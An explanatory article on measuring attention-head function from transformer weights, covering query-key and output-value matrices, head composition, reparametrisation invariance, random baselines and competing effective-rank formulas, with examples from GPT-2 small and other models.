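# What attention-head weights reveal about function: effective rank, alignment and norm measures of query-key and output-value matrices

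## How attention heads read, write and connect through their weights

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Attention heads are the parts that carry information between positions in the text. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as their standard test case, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

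A trained attention head has four fixed weight matrices, which researchers can study without running the model. They can count how many directions a matrix effectively uses, measure how much it stretches a vector, or compare what one head writes with what a later head reads. Researchers hope to use these measures to learn what each head does and which heads work together. Whether this works has to be tested, and the results differ by measure.

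### The residual stream and a head's four matrices

Most of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, with 768 entries in GPT-2 small. It starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Every attention head and every MLP layer (a block of artificial neurons that alternates with attention) then computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Because components only add to the stream, the vector that reaches layer 9 is exactly the sum of the embeddings and all earlier contributions. Researchers can therefore ask which of those contributions any later component reads.

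Write x_i for the stream at position i. Three of a head's matrices shrink the 768 entries to 64: W_Q gives a query q_i = W_Q x_i, W_K gives a key k_i = W_K x_i, and W_V gives a value v_i = W_V x_i. The fourth, W_O, expands 64 numbers back to 768. The head uses them in this order:

1. It scores position j from position i by the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by 8 (the square root of 64).
2. The softmax function turns position i's scores into positive attention weights A_ij that sum to one. Only position i itself and earlier positions take part.
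3. The head averages the values v_j with those weights, and W_O maps the average into the stream at position i.

Queries, keys and values are internal bookkeeping, and no other component has access to them. Substituting their definitions removes them from the formulas (leaving out the division by 8):

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

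The query-key matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K sets where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V sets what it moves from there. This definition of W_QK puts the query on the left and the key on the right, but papers differ. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses the transpose, W_Kᵀ W_Q, and other papers write W_Q W_Kᵀ because they store the weights in the other shape. Transposing W_QK swaps the query and key sides, so comparing results that treat the two sides differently requires checking each paper's convention.

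The formulas leave out layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings. In layer normalisation, GPT-2 recentres and rescales the stream vector each time a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in this step except the rescaling can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Many newer models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. For those models, W_QK alone reproduces the score exactly only when the query and key are at the same position. Li (2026) found this in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* by checking reconstructed scores against the models' own.

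### Rank, singular values, eigenvalues and norms

In GPT-2 small, W_QK is a 768-by-768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is at most 64. W_K reduces each stream vector to a key of 64 numbers, so it sends a space of at least 704 dimensions to zero. Two stream vectors with the same key get the same score from every possible query, because the rest of the product cannot recover the difference between them. The same argument applied to W_V limits the rank of W_OV to 64. Each head therefore reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream, and two heads can easily use subspaces that barely overlap.

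The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a non-negative stretch factor called the singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For W_OV, the head reads along an input direction at the position it attends to and writes along the matching output direction. For W_QK, one direction belongs to the query side and the other to the key side, and the singular value is the score produced by a unit vector along each. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

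As an OV matrix, the 2-by-2 matrix M with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) turns a unit vector along the second axis into an output of length 3 along the first, and a unit vector along the first axis into an output of length 1 along the second. Its singular values are 3 and 1, so its spectral norm is 3 and its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 1), about 3.16. As a QK matrix, M gives a score of 3 to a unit query along the first axis and a unit key along the second, and a score of 1 to a unit query along the second axis and a unit key along the first.

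A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv, so the matrix returns a multiple of its input. In our example, M has eigenvalues √3 and −√3. It maps the vector (√3, 1) to (3, √3), which is √3 times the input, and it maps (−√3, 1) to −√3 times itself, which reverses its direction. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has the same singular values and norms as M, but its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts, regardless of the direction of the output. Tests for copying heads use the signs of eigenvalues because eigenvalues compare the output with the input. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, when a matrix rotates vectors instead of only stretching or flipping them.

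All of this can be computed without building the large matrix. Yang and colleagues use the 64-by-64 product (W_Q W_Qᵀ)(W_K W_Kᵀ), whose eigenvalues are the squares of W_QK's non-zero singular values. On Qwen2.5-7B, where heads have dimension 128 and the residual stream has dimension 3,584, this reduces the arithmetic roughly a thousandfold.

### Composition and the induction circuit

Heads in different layers interact through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues use the term "composition" for cases where a later head uses what an earlier head wrote. The later head can use it to compute its query (Q-composition), its key (K-composition) or its value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. In V-composition, the two heads together act like an extra "virtual" head. For example, two previous-token heads in a row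 can carry information from two positions back.

The best-understood case of K-composition is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the model has to predict the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two heads at work:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from "sat" to the token before it and writes information about "cat" into the stream at "sat".
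2. An induction head, in a later layer, forms a query at the second "cat". Its key at "sat" now includes the information about "cat", so query and key match and the head attends to "sat".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "sat" to the output and makes it a more likely prediction.

A first-layer head cannot match on the preceding token in this way, because its key at "sat" depends only on that token and its position. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models.

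The weights show the connection directly. If the previous-token head attends entirely to position j−1, it adds W_OV^prev x_(j−1) to the stream at position j. The induction head's score from position i then contains the term

x_iᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev x_(j−1)

which compares the current token with the token before position j. The matrix in the middle, W_QK^ind W_OV^prev, involves no text at all. If it were zero, nothing the first head wrote could reach the second head's keys, whatever the prompt. The composition score turns the size of such a product into a number between 0 and 1. By that statistic Li found that previous-token head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) ranks first among all earlier heads for each of three induction heads, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9.

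Real circuits tend to involve more than a single pair of heads. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### The indirect-object circuit

Many of the head labels that researchers use to test weight measures come from a larger circuit in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal about the repeated name's position. Induction heads, which use the output of previous-token heads, write much the same signal. At the final position, the inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10)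 read this signal from the second "John" through their values and write into the queries of the name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which lowers the name movers' attention to "John". Name movers copy whatever name they attend to, so the output is "Mary". Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) make "Mary" less likely, and backup name movers take over the copying only when an experimenter disables the regular ones. With every head outside the circuit disabled, the model keeps 87% of its usual margin between the two names.

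The two circuits together include a known example of each kind of composition, and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) chose their test cases in *Talking Heads* for this reason.

| Kind | Product of weights | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | W_QK (later head) × W_OV (earlier head) | previous-token head 4.11 into induction head 5.1 |
| Q-composition | W_QKᵀ (later head) × W_OV (earlier head) | inhibition head 7.9 into name mover 9.9 |
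| V-composition | W_OV (later head) × W_OV (earlier head) | duplicate-token head 3.0 into inhibition head 7.9 |

These labels are good but open to dispute. Wang and colleagues did not run the weight-level checks that would fully confirm their duplicate-token and induction heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) repeated the scoring and replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5 in the duplicate-token class.

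### Three kinds of evidence

A weight measure is any number computed from the matrices alone. Researchers compare it with behavioural scores and the results of interventions to test whether it tracks a head's function.

A behavioural score comes from running the model on chosen input and recording what the head does. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads this way, because weight analysis becomes much harder in large models with MLP layers. They show the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and require that the head attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's probability. The first half of the test reduces to an average. For a sequence of N tokens shown twice, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the induction score as

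I = (1/(N−1)) Σ a(i, i−N+1), summed over i from N+1 to 2N−1

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. With A B C D E A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, and the formula takes its attention to position 2, the first B. A head that always attends to the predicted token scores 1.

A high score does not establish which mechanism produces the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with position embeddings in its residual stream, such as GPT-2, can produce the same behaviour with another algorithm that does arithmetic on positions. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) therefore uses the term "behavioural induction heads" and treats the score as a proxy.

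Interventions change something inside the model to measure the effect on its output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a reference set of texts (mean ablation). Mean ablation is usually fairer, since later components may rely on that average as a constant. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example: a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Restoring a correct activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it in a correct run tests whether it is necessary. Path patching confines the replacement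 to a single route, such as from one inhibition head to a name mover's query, so it tests the connection that a composition measure is meant to estimate from the weights. Weight editing alters the matrices themselves. For example, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of a head to zero and reran the model.

Intervention results also need careful interpretation. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the margin between the two names fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated, so that result alone would make the name movers look unimportant. Interventions also need controls. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on repeated sequences from 4.05% to zero, while ablating matched random heads left it at 4.40%. This fits the two-head account, although the starting accuracy was low.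 The parallel result for OLMo 1B is much weaker. Accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero, but ablating random heads changed it more, raising it to 2.20%.

Behavioural scores and patching results both depend on which prompts are chosen. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports conclusions only about the distribution of prompts used. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, add that a head may do different things on different inputs, so any given set of prompts can miss a function, and that a full survey might require running the whole training corpus, which outsiders often cannot obtain. Weight measures need no data and take little compute. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible connection between components in GPT-2 small, 630 million in total, in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and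 did the same for the far larger Pythia-6.9B in 11 minutes.

In Wang's terms, the weights describe the channels a model permits, but they don't show which ones it uses on a given text. Elhelo and Geva multiplied each head's OV matrix by the model's token embeddings to get a score for every pair of tokens, then counted how often a head maps, for example, a country to its capital. Removing the heads that scored highest on that relation cut one model's accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. For turning a word into its last letter, the weight score in Llama-3.1 8B correlated at 0.67 with what heads wrote when they could attend only to the word itself. The correlation dropped to 0.36 when they could also attend to the rest of the prompt. An OV matrix determines what a head would write if it attended to a word, but whether it attends there depends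 on the QK matrix and the rest of the text.

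## What a weight measurement must be independent of, and what to compare it with

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same attention head. A useful measure must give the same value for all of them, because otherwise it may depend on arbitrary coordinates inside the head and be unrelated to what the head does. It also needs a baseline, because we can't tell whether a composition score of 0.1 is high or low without knowing what random matrices give.

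### Changing the weights without changing the head

Queries and keys affect the model only through their dot products. For a head in GPT-2 small, take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix G, multiply W_Q by G, and multiply W_K by the inverse transpose of G, written G⁻ᵀ. The two changes cancel:

(G W_Q)ᵀ (G⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Gᵀ G⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K = W_QK

This change, called a reparametrisation, leaves every score, and therefore every model output, the same. The value side allows one too, since replacing W_V with H W_V and W_O with W_O H⁻¹ leaves W_OV unchanged for any invertible H. Each head can have its own G and H. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that, for all but exceptional weights, only these changes and reordering the heads preserve a layer's function on every possible input.

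Suppose W_Q and W_K are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and G is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. Multiplying W_Q by G and W_K by the inverse of G turns them into diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), but W_QK is still the identity. The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm, which roughly counts the directions in which the matrix acts strongly. For W_Q it falls from (1 + 1)/1 = 2 to (100 + 0.01)/100 = 1.0001. A researcher who looked only at W_Q would conclude that the head had gone from using two directions to one, although it behaves identically on every input.

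| Measure | Effect of changing G or H |
|---|---|
| Norms, singular values or stable rank of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O alone | changes |
| Cosine between two keys, or two queries, of one head | changes |
| Exact rank of a single matrix | none |
| Subspace of the stream that a head reads from or writes to | none |
| Norms, singular values and eigenvalues of W_QK and W_OV | none |
| Composition score (computed from the products) | none |
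| Projection Kernel (computed from the subspaces) | none |

Li checked the fifth row numerically. A random G left W_QK and its eigenvalues unchanged to about 14 decimal places but changed the column norms of the separate matrices. The third row separates two results that Yamagiwa and colleagues report for GPT-2 small. All of its query, key, value and output matrices have rank 64 in any coordinates. Their effective ranks average fairly close to 64 but are noticeably lower in some heads, particularly for W_O. A different H would change the effective ranks, so a low effective rank for W_O is not evidence that the head writes to few directions.

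Existing measurements only partly show how far real models stray from neutral coordinates. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) found that rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 was enough to balance the norms of paired matrices in eight public checkpoints. The overall scales are therefore close to balanced, but individual directions may still be stretched unevenly. Compression software also reparametrises models deliberately. Some quantisation methods equalise the ranges of neighbouring weight matrices, and some pruning methods rotate the internal coordinates before deleting rows and columns.

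Kim also showed that rescaling can distort a measurement based on gradients instead of weights. Multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c leaves the model's output unchanged, but it divides the gradient for W_Q by c and multiplies the gradient for W_K by c. Kim rescaled the heads of a sentiment classifier this way, confirmed that its predictions had not changed, and then used gradient size to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. The two sets differed in four heads. One pruned model had 94.84% accuracy and the other had 50.92%, which is about the level of guessing. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests.

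Training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, but argue that a quantity which differs between equivalent sets of weights is a property of the weights and the training run together. Researchers must therefore show that it is stable across random seeds before they generalise from it. Such a quantity may still be informative about training. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimiser is equivariant to changes between equivalent sets of weights, so two equivalent starting points can train along different paths. But the quantity still can't support an explanation of what a head computes. For example, Yao and colleagues show that KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys with a high cosine similarity to others,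 can discard different tokens under equivalent sets of weights.

### Layer normalisation and biases

After recentring and rescaling the stream vector, GPT-2's layer normalisation multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Folding moves the gain into the head's matrices. For example, with gains of 4 and 0.5, a row (1, 1) of W_Q becomes (4, 0.5), and the model then runs with all gains set to one. In full, W_Q becomes W_Q D C, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains and C is the matrix that subtracts the mean. W_K and W_V change likewise. W_O becomes C W_O, because the next normalisation would subtract the mean anyway.

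This preprocessing leaves the model's output unchanged but changes W_QK and W_OV. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 strongest connections between heads in GPT-2 small for each of Q-, K- and V-composition, before and after preprocessing. With the Projection Kernel, 57 of the 60 connections stayed on the lists. With the composition score, only 16 did (one for Q-composition, four for K-composition and 11 for V-composition). Over all pairs of heads and all 16 pairings of matrix types, Projection Kernel values before and after had an average correlation of 0.989. For the composition score, the correlation was as low as 0.546 in one pairing.

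Unlike two choices of G, the raw and folded versions are not equally valid. A product of raw matrices leaves out the gain, which the model applies every time the head reads the stream, so the folded product describes the head more faithfully. Li folds before computing anything. For composition scores, at least, a published value means little unless the paper states which weights it used. The software can change which weights are used without the researcher noticing. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, folded by default in the June 2025 version, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used for their experiments. Since version 3.0 (April 2026), its new loading route has kept the original weights unless the user asks for folding, and version 4.0 removed the old route.

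Biases fall outside the products altogether. GPT-2 adds a vector b_Q to each query and b_K to each key, which makes the score

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + terms that do not depend on j

The softmax cancels the last terms because they add the same amount to all of position i's scores. The middle term remains, and it changes a given token's score by the same amount for every query. A head can therefore favour certain tokens whatever the current token is, and this preference does not appear in W_QK. Folding adds to the middle term because it moves the layer normalisation bias into b_Q and b_K.

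Because of the same cancellation, heads that attend identically on real text can have different W_QK matrices. For example, if all stream vectors have the same component along some direction u, adding a matrix of the form a uᵀ to W_QK adds a constant to each position's scores and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, points out that measures built on W_QK are sensitive to such shifts, but expects weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, to keep these unused components small.

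### Rotary positions, normalised queries and shared keys

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) put a rotation between W_Q and W_K. The head groups its coordinates into pairs and turns each pair at its own frequency, so the score depends on the distance Δ between the two positions:

score = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K x_j

where R(Δ) is the combined rotation. The head now has a family of query-key matrices, one per distance, and W_QK is the member for distance zero. Tran and colleagues prove that the only changes of basis which preserve the whole family rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head of dimension 128, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The value and output matrices never meet the rotation, so H remains free.

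In the earlier example, suppose the two coordinates form one rotary pair. At a distance where the pair has turned by 90 degrees, the original head's matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). After the change by G = diag(10, 0.1), it has rows (0, −100) and (0.01, 0). The two versions behave differently even though W_QK is the identity for both. Bento uses the variation within the family to measure how strongly a head can respond to position.

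Single-matrix measures remain unreliable under RoPE. In a head with two rotary pairs, G = diag(10, 10, 0.1, 0.1) is a permitted change. If W_Q is the identity, this change lowers its stable rank from 4 to about 2. Yao and colleagues prove the general result for norms and cosines of keys.

Normalising queries and keys (QK-norm) alters the picture more. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it. The head divides each query and key by its own root-mean-square size and multiplies the coordinates by learned gains, which stops the scores from growing out of control in training. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, separate the two parts: the gains are fixed, so one can absorb them into the weights, but the divisor differs from token to token and no fixed matrix can reproduce it. Leaving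 out constants and position, the score is

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ D W_K x_j / (‖W_Q x_i‖ ‖W_K x_j‖)

where D now holds the combined query and key gains. This is no longer a function of W_QK. Doubling W_Q doubles both norms of W_QK and leaves every score as it was. Conversely, G = diag(10, 0.1) was harmless in the original example but now changes the behaviour. With all gains equal to one and both stream vectors equal to (1, 1), the normalised dot product drops from 1 to 0.02.

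In models with QK-norm, the norm of W_QK can't show how sharply a head attends. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) describes how QK-norm removes the input's own norm from the score and leaves the scale to the learned gains. Tao and colleagues tested this with three models of 190 million parameters by swapping the lengths of keys between tokens while keeping their directions. Loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by only 0.00012 with QK-norm. An alternative, QK-Clip, shrinks the query and key weights during training whenever a score passes a threshold. This preserves the role of W_QK, but its norm then partly reflects the threshold the developers chose.

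Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same W_K and W_V. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that all heads in a group must then use the same G and the same H. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) combines this with the restriction from RoPE. By its formula, a layer of Llama-3-8B, with 32 query heads in groups of four, has 1,024 free numbers on the query-key side, compared with 524,288 for separate heads without RoPE.

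Each head still has its own W_QK, but heads in the same group are no longer independent examples. They read their keys from the same subspace by construction, so a perfect overlap between their key subspaces is not evidence that they share a function. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct out of their search for hub heads because its repeated matrices produced many tied scores.

Multi-head latent attention, introduced in DeepSeek-V2, shares more between heads. It compresses each stream vector into a shorter vector, normalises it, and computes the keys and values of every head in the layer from the result, while a separate small key carries position. The 114-million-parameter model trained in *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) has a 512-dimensional stream and a 128-dimensional shared vector. Multiplying the matrices still gives the content part of each head's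 W_QK, up to a divisor that depends on the token, but the positional part needs its own product. All heads in the layer read content through the same 128 dimensions, so their key and value subspaces would overlap more than those of separate heads even if their individual weights were random.

### Random baselines

A measure that passes these checks still needs a reference value. Researchers use four kinds of baseline, which hold different things fixed.

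| Baseline | What it shares with the trained head | What a difference can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrices | shape and maximum rank | any departure from random weights, including in scale |
| Same singular values, random directions | also norms and effective rank | how the input and output directions relate |
| Other heads in the same layer | depth, architecture and training | something particular to this head |
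| Same model at training step 0 | architecture and initialisation | training |

Gaussian baselines multiply matrices with independent, normally distributed entries. Comparing against them helps avoid mistaking an effect of matrix shape for something learned. For example, Li notes that a random W_QK is already strongly asymmetric. For subspace overlap, the equivalent baseline is a pair of random subspaces of the right dimension. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate distribution for this overlap but advise caution in using it for significance tests. In GPT-2 small, even the pairing of matrix types closest to random, value with output, had a visibly different spread.

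The second baseline keeps the head's singular values and draws new input and output directions at random. Norms and effective rank depend only on the singular values, so they are the same as in the trained head, and this baseline cannot test them. It is suited to measures based on eigenvalues or symmetry. Li applied it to W_QK in GPT-2 small with two measures of asymmetry, and 141 of the 144 heads differed from the baseline by more than two standard deviations on at least one measure. A difference found in nearly every head is not evidence for any specific function.

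Comparing a head with others in its layer is a stricter test of whether it is special. It also removes effects of depth. The norms of QK and OV matrices in GPT-2 small vary from layer to layer, so a ranking across the whole model can pick out layers instead of functions. But neighbouring heads may have the same function or share weights, which weakens the comparison. In Llama-3-8B, Li found that 55% to 79% of the variance lay between groups of heads with a common key matrix, so four heads from one group provide much less evidence than four independent heads.

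The untrained model is the most direct control for architecture and initialisation. It matters most for norms, because their starting values depend on how the developers scaled the initial weights. This comparison requires a checkpoint saved before training, which the Pythia models provide. Li found that at step 0 every head in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m had the value expected from random matrices, so for that measure Gaussian matrices were an adequate substitute for the untrained model. A difference from step 0 can still come from an effect of training that all heads share, such as weight decay.

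The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. On Li's measure of how far W_QK acts as a rotation, the previous-token heads of Pythia-410m lie at or slightly above the random value, while the median head lies 11 standard deviations below it. The median head therefore looks unusual when compared with random matrices, whereas the previous-token heads stand out from the other heads. The strongest previous-token head, head 5.2, has a score of 0.95 out of 1 for previous-token behavior.

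## Effective rank: how many directions a head uses

In GPT-2 small, W_QK and W_OV have rank 64 in every head, so exact rank cannot distinguish the heads. But a rank-64 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 0.001 behaves almost exactly like a rank-one matrix. Effective rank takes the sizes of the singular values into account. Del Giudice (2020) explains such measures as an equivalent number, meaning the number of perpendicular directions of equal strength that would match the unequal ones in the data.

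Interpretability researchers often take a low effective rank as a sign that a head does one specialised job, and a high one as a sign that it does several. Whether that holds depends on the job, the model's training, the formula for effective rank, and whether the researcher measured the head's weights or its activity.

### Several formulas with the same name

Roy and Vetterli introduced the term in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal-processing problems. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the shares add up to one like probabilities. They then compute the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread, and take its exponential to get the effective rank. For example, singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and an entropy of 1.21 (in natural logarithms), so the effective rank is 3.36.

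The participation ratio squares the sum of the values and divides it by the sum of their squares, which gives 8²/22, or 2.91. Many researchers apply the same formula to the squared singular values (16, 4, 1 and 1) and get 22²/274, or 1.77. The stable rank is 22/16, or 1.38. Another common method counts the directions needed to reach 99% of the sum of squares. The first three reach only 95.5%, so the count is 4.

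The table adds a second matrix, with one singular value of 10 and sixty of 1.

| Measure | Formula | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 10 and sixty 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank (Roy and Vetterli) | exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i / Σσ | 3.36 | 50.4 |
| Entropy rank, squared values | the same, with p_i = σ_i² / Σσ² | 2.28 | 9.0 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ)² / Σσ² | 2.91 | 30.6 |
| Participation ratio, squared values | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1.77 | 2.5 |
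| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | 1.38 | 1.6 |
| 99% count | smallest k with σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≥ 0.99 Σσ² | 4 | 60 |

The formulas give different weight to small singular values, which can reverse a comparison between two heads. A matrix with four equal singular values scores 4 on every row. The matrix in the last column scores about twelve times that by Roy and Vetterli's formula, but less than half that by stable rank.

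Papers use the same names for different formulas, so their values are comparable only when the formulas match. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses "participation ratio" for the entropy rank on squared values. Mechanistic Validity, a project that sets criteria for claims about circuits, uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio in *Criterion C2 — Structural Plausibility* and for an entropy measure in *B02 — Effective Rank*. A doctoral thesis by Yunis (2026), *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, defines effective rank as the entropy itself, without the exponential, and then divides it by the exact rank. By that definition, the first matrix in the table scores 0.30, which is not a number of directions.

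### Copying takes many directions

Mechanistic Validity's criterion for copying heads requires W_OV to be close to rank one, with a singular value gap of at least 0.8. Its *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis* explains that a head with a single interpretable operation, such as copying the previous token, should have one or two dominant singular values, while a flatter spectrum points to several operations at once.

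Copying needs many directions in W_OV, even though we describe it as one operation. A W_OV of rank one has a single output direction u, so everything it writes is a positive or negative multiple of u. Whatever the head attends to, the token it directly promotes most is either the one that best matches u or the one that best matches −u. Such a head could copy "Mary" and "John" correctly, but not a third name. If four tokens have perpendicular vectors and a head copies each of them equally well, its W_OV needs four equal singular values, so its effective rank is 4 by every formula. The name movers in GPT-2 small have to handle many different names, so a W_OV close to rank one would be evidence against that label.

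Rank one is enough for a head that passes on a yes-or-no signal, such as "this name has appeared before", because the head needs only one direction to read the signal and one to write it. Merullo and colleagues found that some connections between heads work through a single direction.

The same distinction applies to where heads attend. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if the current token is 'in' and 'keep' came earlier, predict 'mind'". It needs one query direction, one key direction and one output direction. An induction head has to match whatever token repeats, so its W_QK needs many directions, and its W_OV needs many to copy the next token. According to a 2025 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, a penalty that favours low rank should split independent skip-trigrams into separate heads with rank-one matrices, but keep an induction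 mechanism together in one head of higher rank, provided that its matching and copying parts use mostly separate subspaces. Both kinds of head are specialised, but their ranks differ because a skip-trigram head responds to a single pair of tokens, while an induction head responds to almost any token.

Mechanistic Validity requires a comparison with random heads from the same layer, and its page on effective rank warns that the measure does not establish a causal role. These precautions are sensible, but they don't fix the rule for copying heads. A researcher who followed the rule would still reject a good copying head if it had a higher rank than its neighbours.

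### How weight decay lowers rank

A low rank can also come from the optimiser. Most developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent this has the same effect as adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the training loss.

For a head, the penalty applies to W_Q and W_K separately and equals ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) up to a constant factor, where the norms are Frobenius norms. Many pairs of factors give the same W_QK, and the penalty favours the pair for which this sum is smallest. For example, suppose a single direction has a singular value of 4. If W_Q contributes a factor of 4 and W_K a factor of 1, the penalty is ½(16 + 1), or 8.5. If each contributes a factor of 2, the penalty is ½(4 + 4), or 4, which is the minimum for any split. In general, the minimum penalty for a direction equals its singular value, and the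 minimum for the whole matrix is the sum of the singular values of W_QK, known as its nuclear norm.

A penalty on the sum of singular values reduces them all by the same amount, so the smallest reach zero first, whereas a penalty on the sum of their squares shrinks them all in proportion. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) derive the first effect in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* for a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs. In their solution, if the singular values would be 4, 2, 1 and 1 without weight decay, weight decay of strength 1 changes them to 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the entropy rank falls from 3.36 to 1.75. If the network had one matrix instead of two factors, the same weight decay would give 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy rank would stay at 3.36.

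Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that, for any differentiable loss, every local minimum under the penalty on the factors corresponds to a local minimum under a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, with the product's rank capped at the head dimension. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially, so the pressure towards low rank begins long before training converges. For AdamW, which is used to train most language models, the argument that the solutions match relies on simplifying assumptions.

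Their experiments support the prediction. They trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay only in the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their unsquared sum. More decay lowered the rank of both W_QK and W_OV, and the effect was already noticeable at the usual setting of 0.1. Performance hardly changed. With decay elsewhere fixed at 0.1, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 without decay in the attention layers, 11.67 with decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25.

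They also examined Llama 2 7B, where matching rows of W_Q and W_K had nearly equal norms, as they must when the weight-decay penalty is as small as possible for a given product of the two matrices. This shows that weight decay was acting much like a nuclear-norm penalty. Measuring how far the rank fell would require a version of Llama 2 trained without weight decay.

More recent and larger experiments found a weaker effect at the usual setting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained OLMo-2 and Llama-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, weight decay of 0.1 left W_QK and W_OV near full rank. Weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of W_QK, while W_OV stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of W_OV hardly changed with weight decay up to 1.0, but at higher values it collapsed,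 as did performance.

Models trained with stronger decay than usual also did better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues conjecture that a lower-rank W_QK helps by keeping a model from fitting noise. But stronger decay also changed the models' internal representations and reduced overfitting, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of rank.

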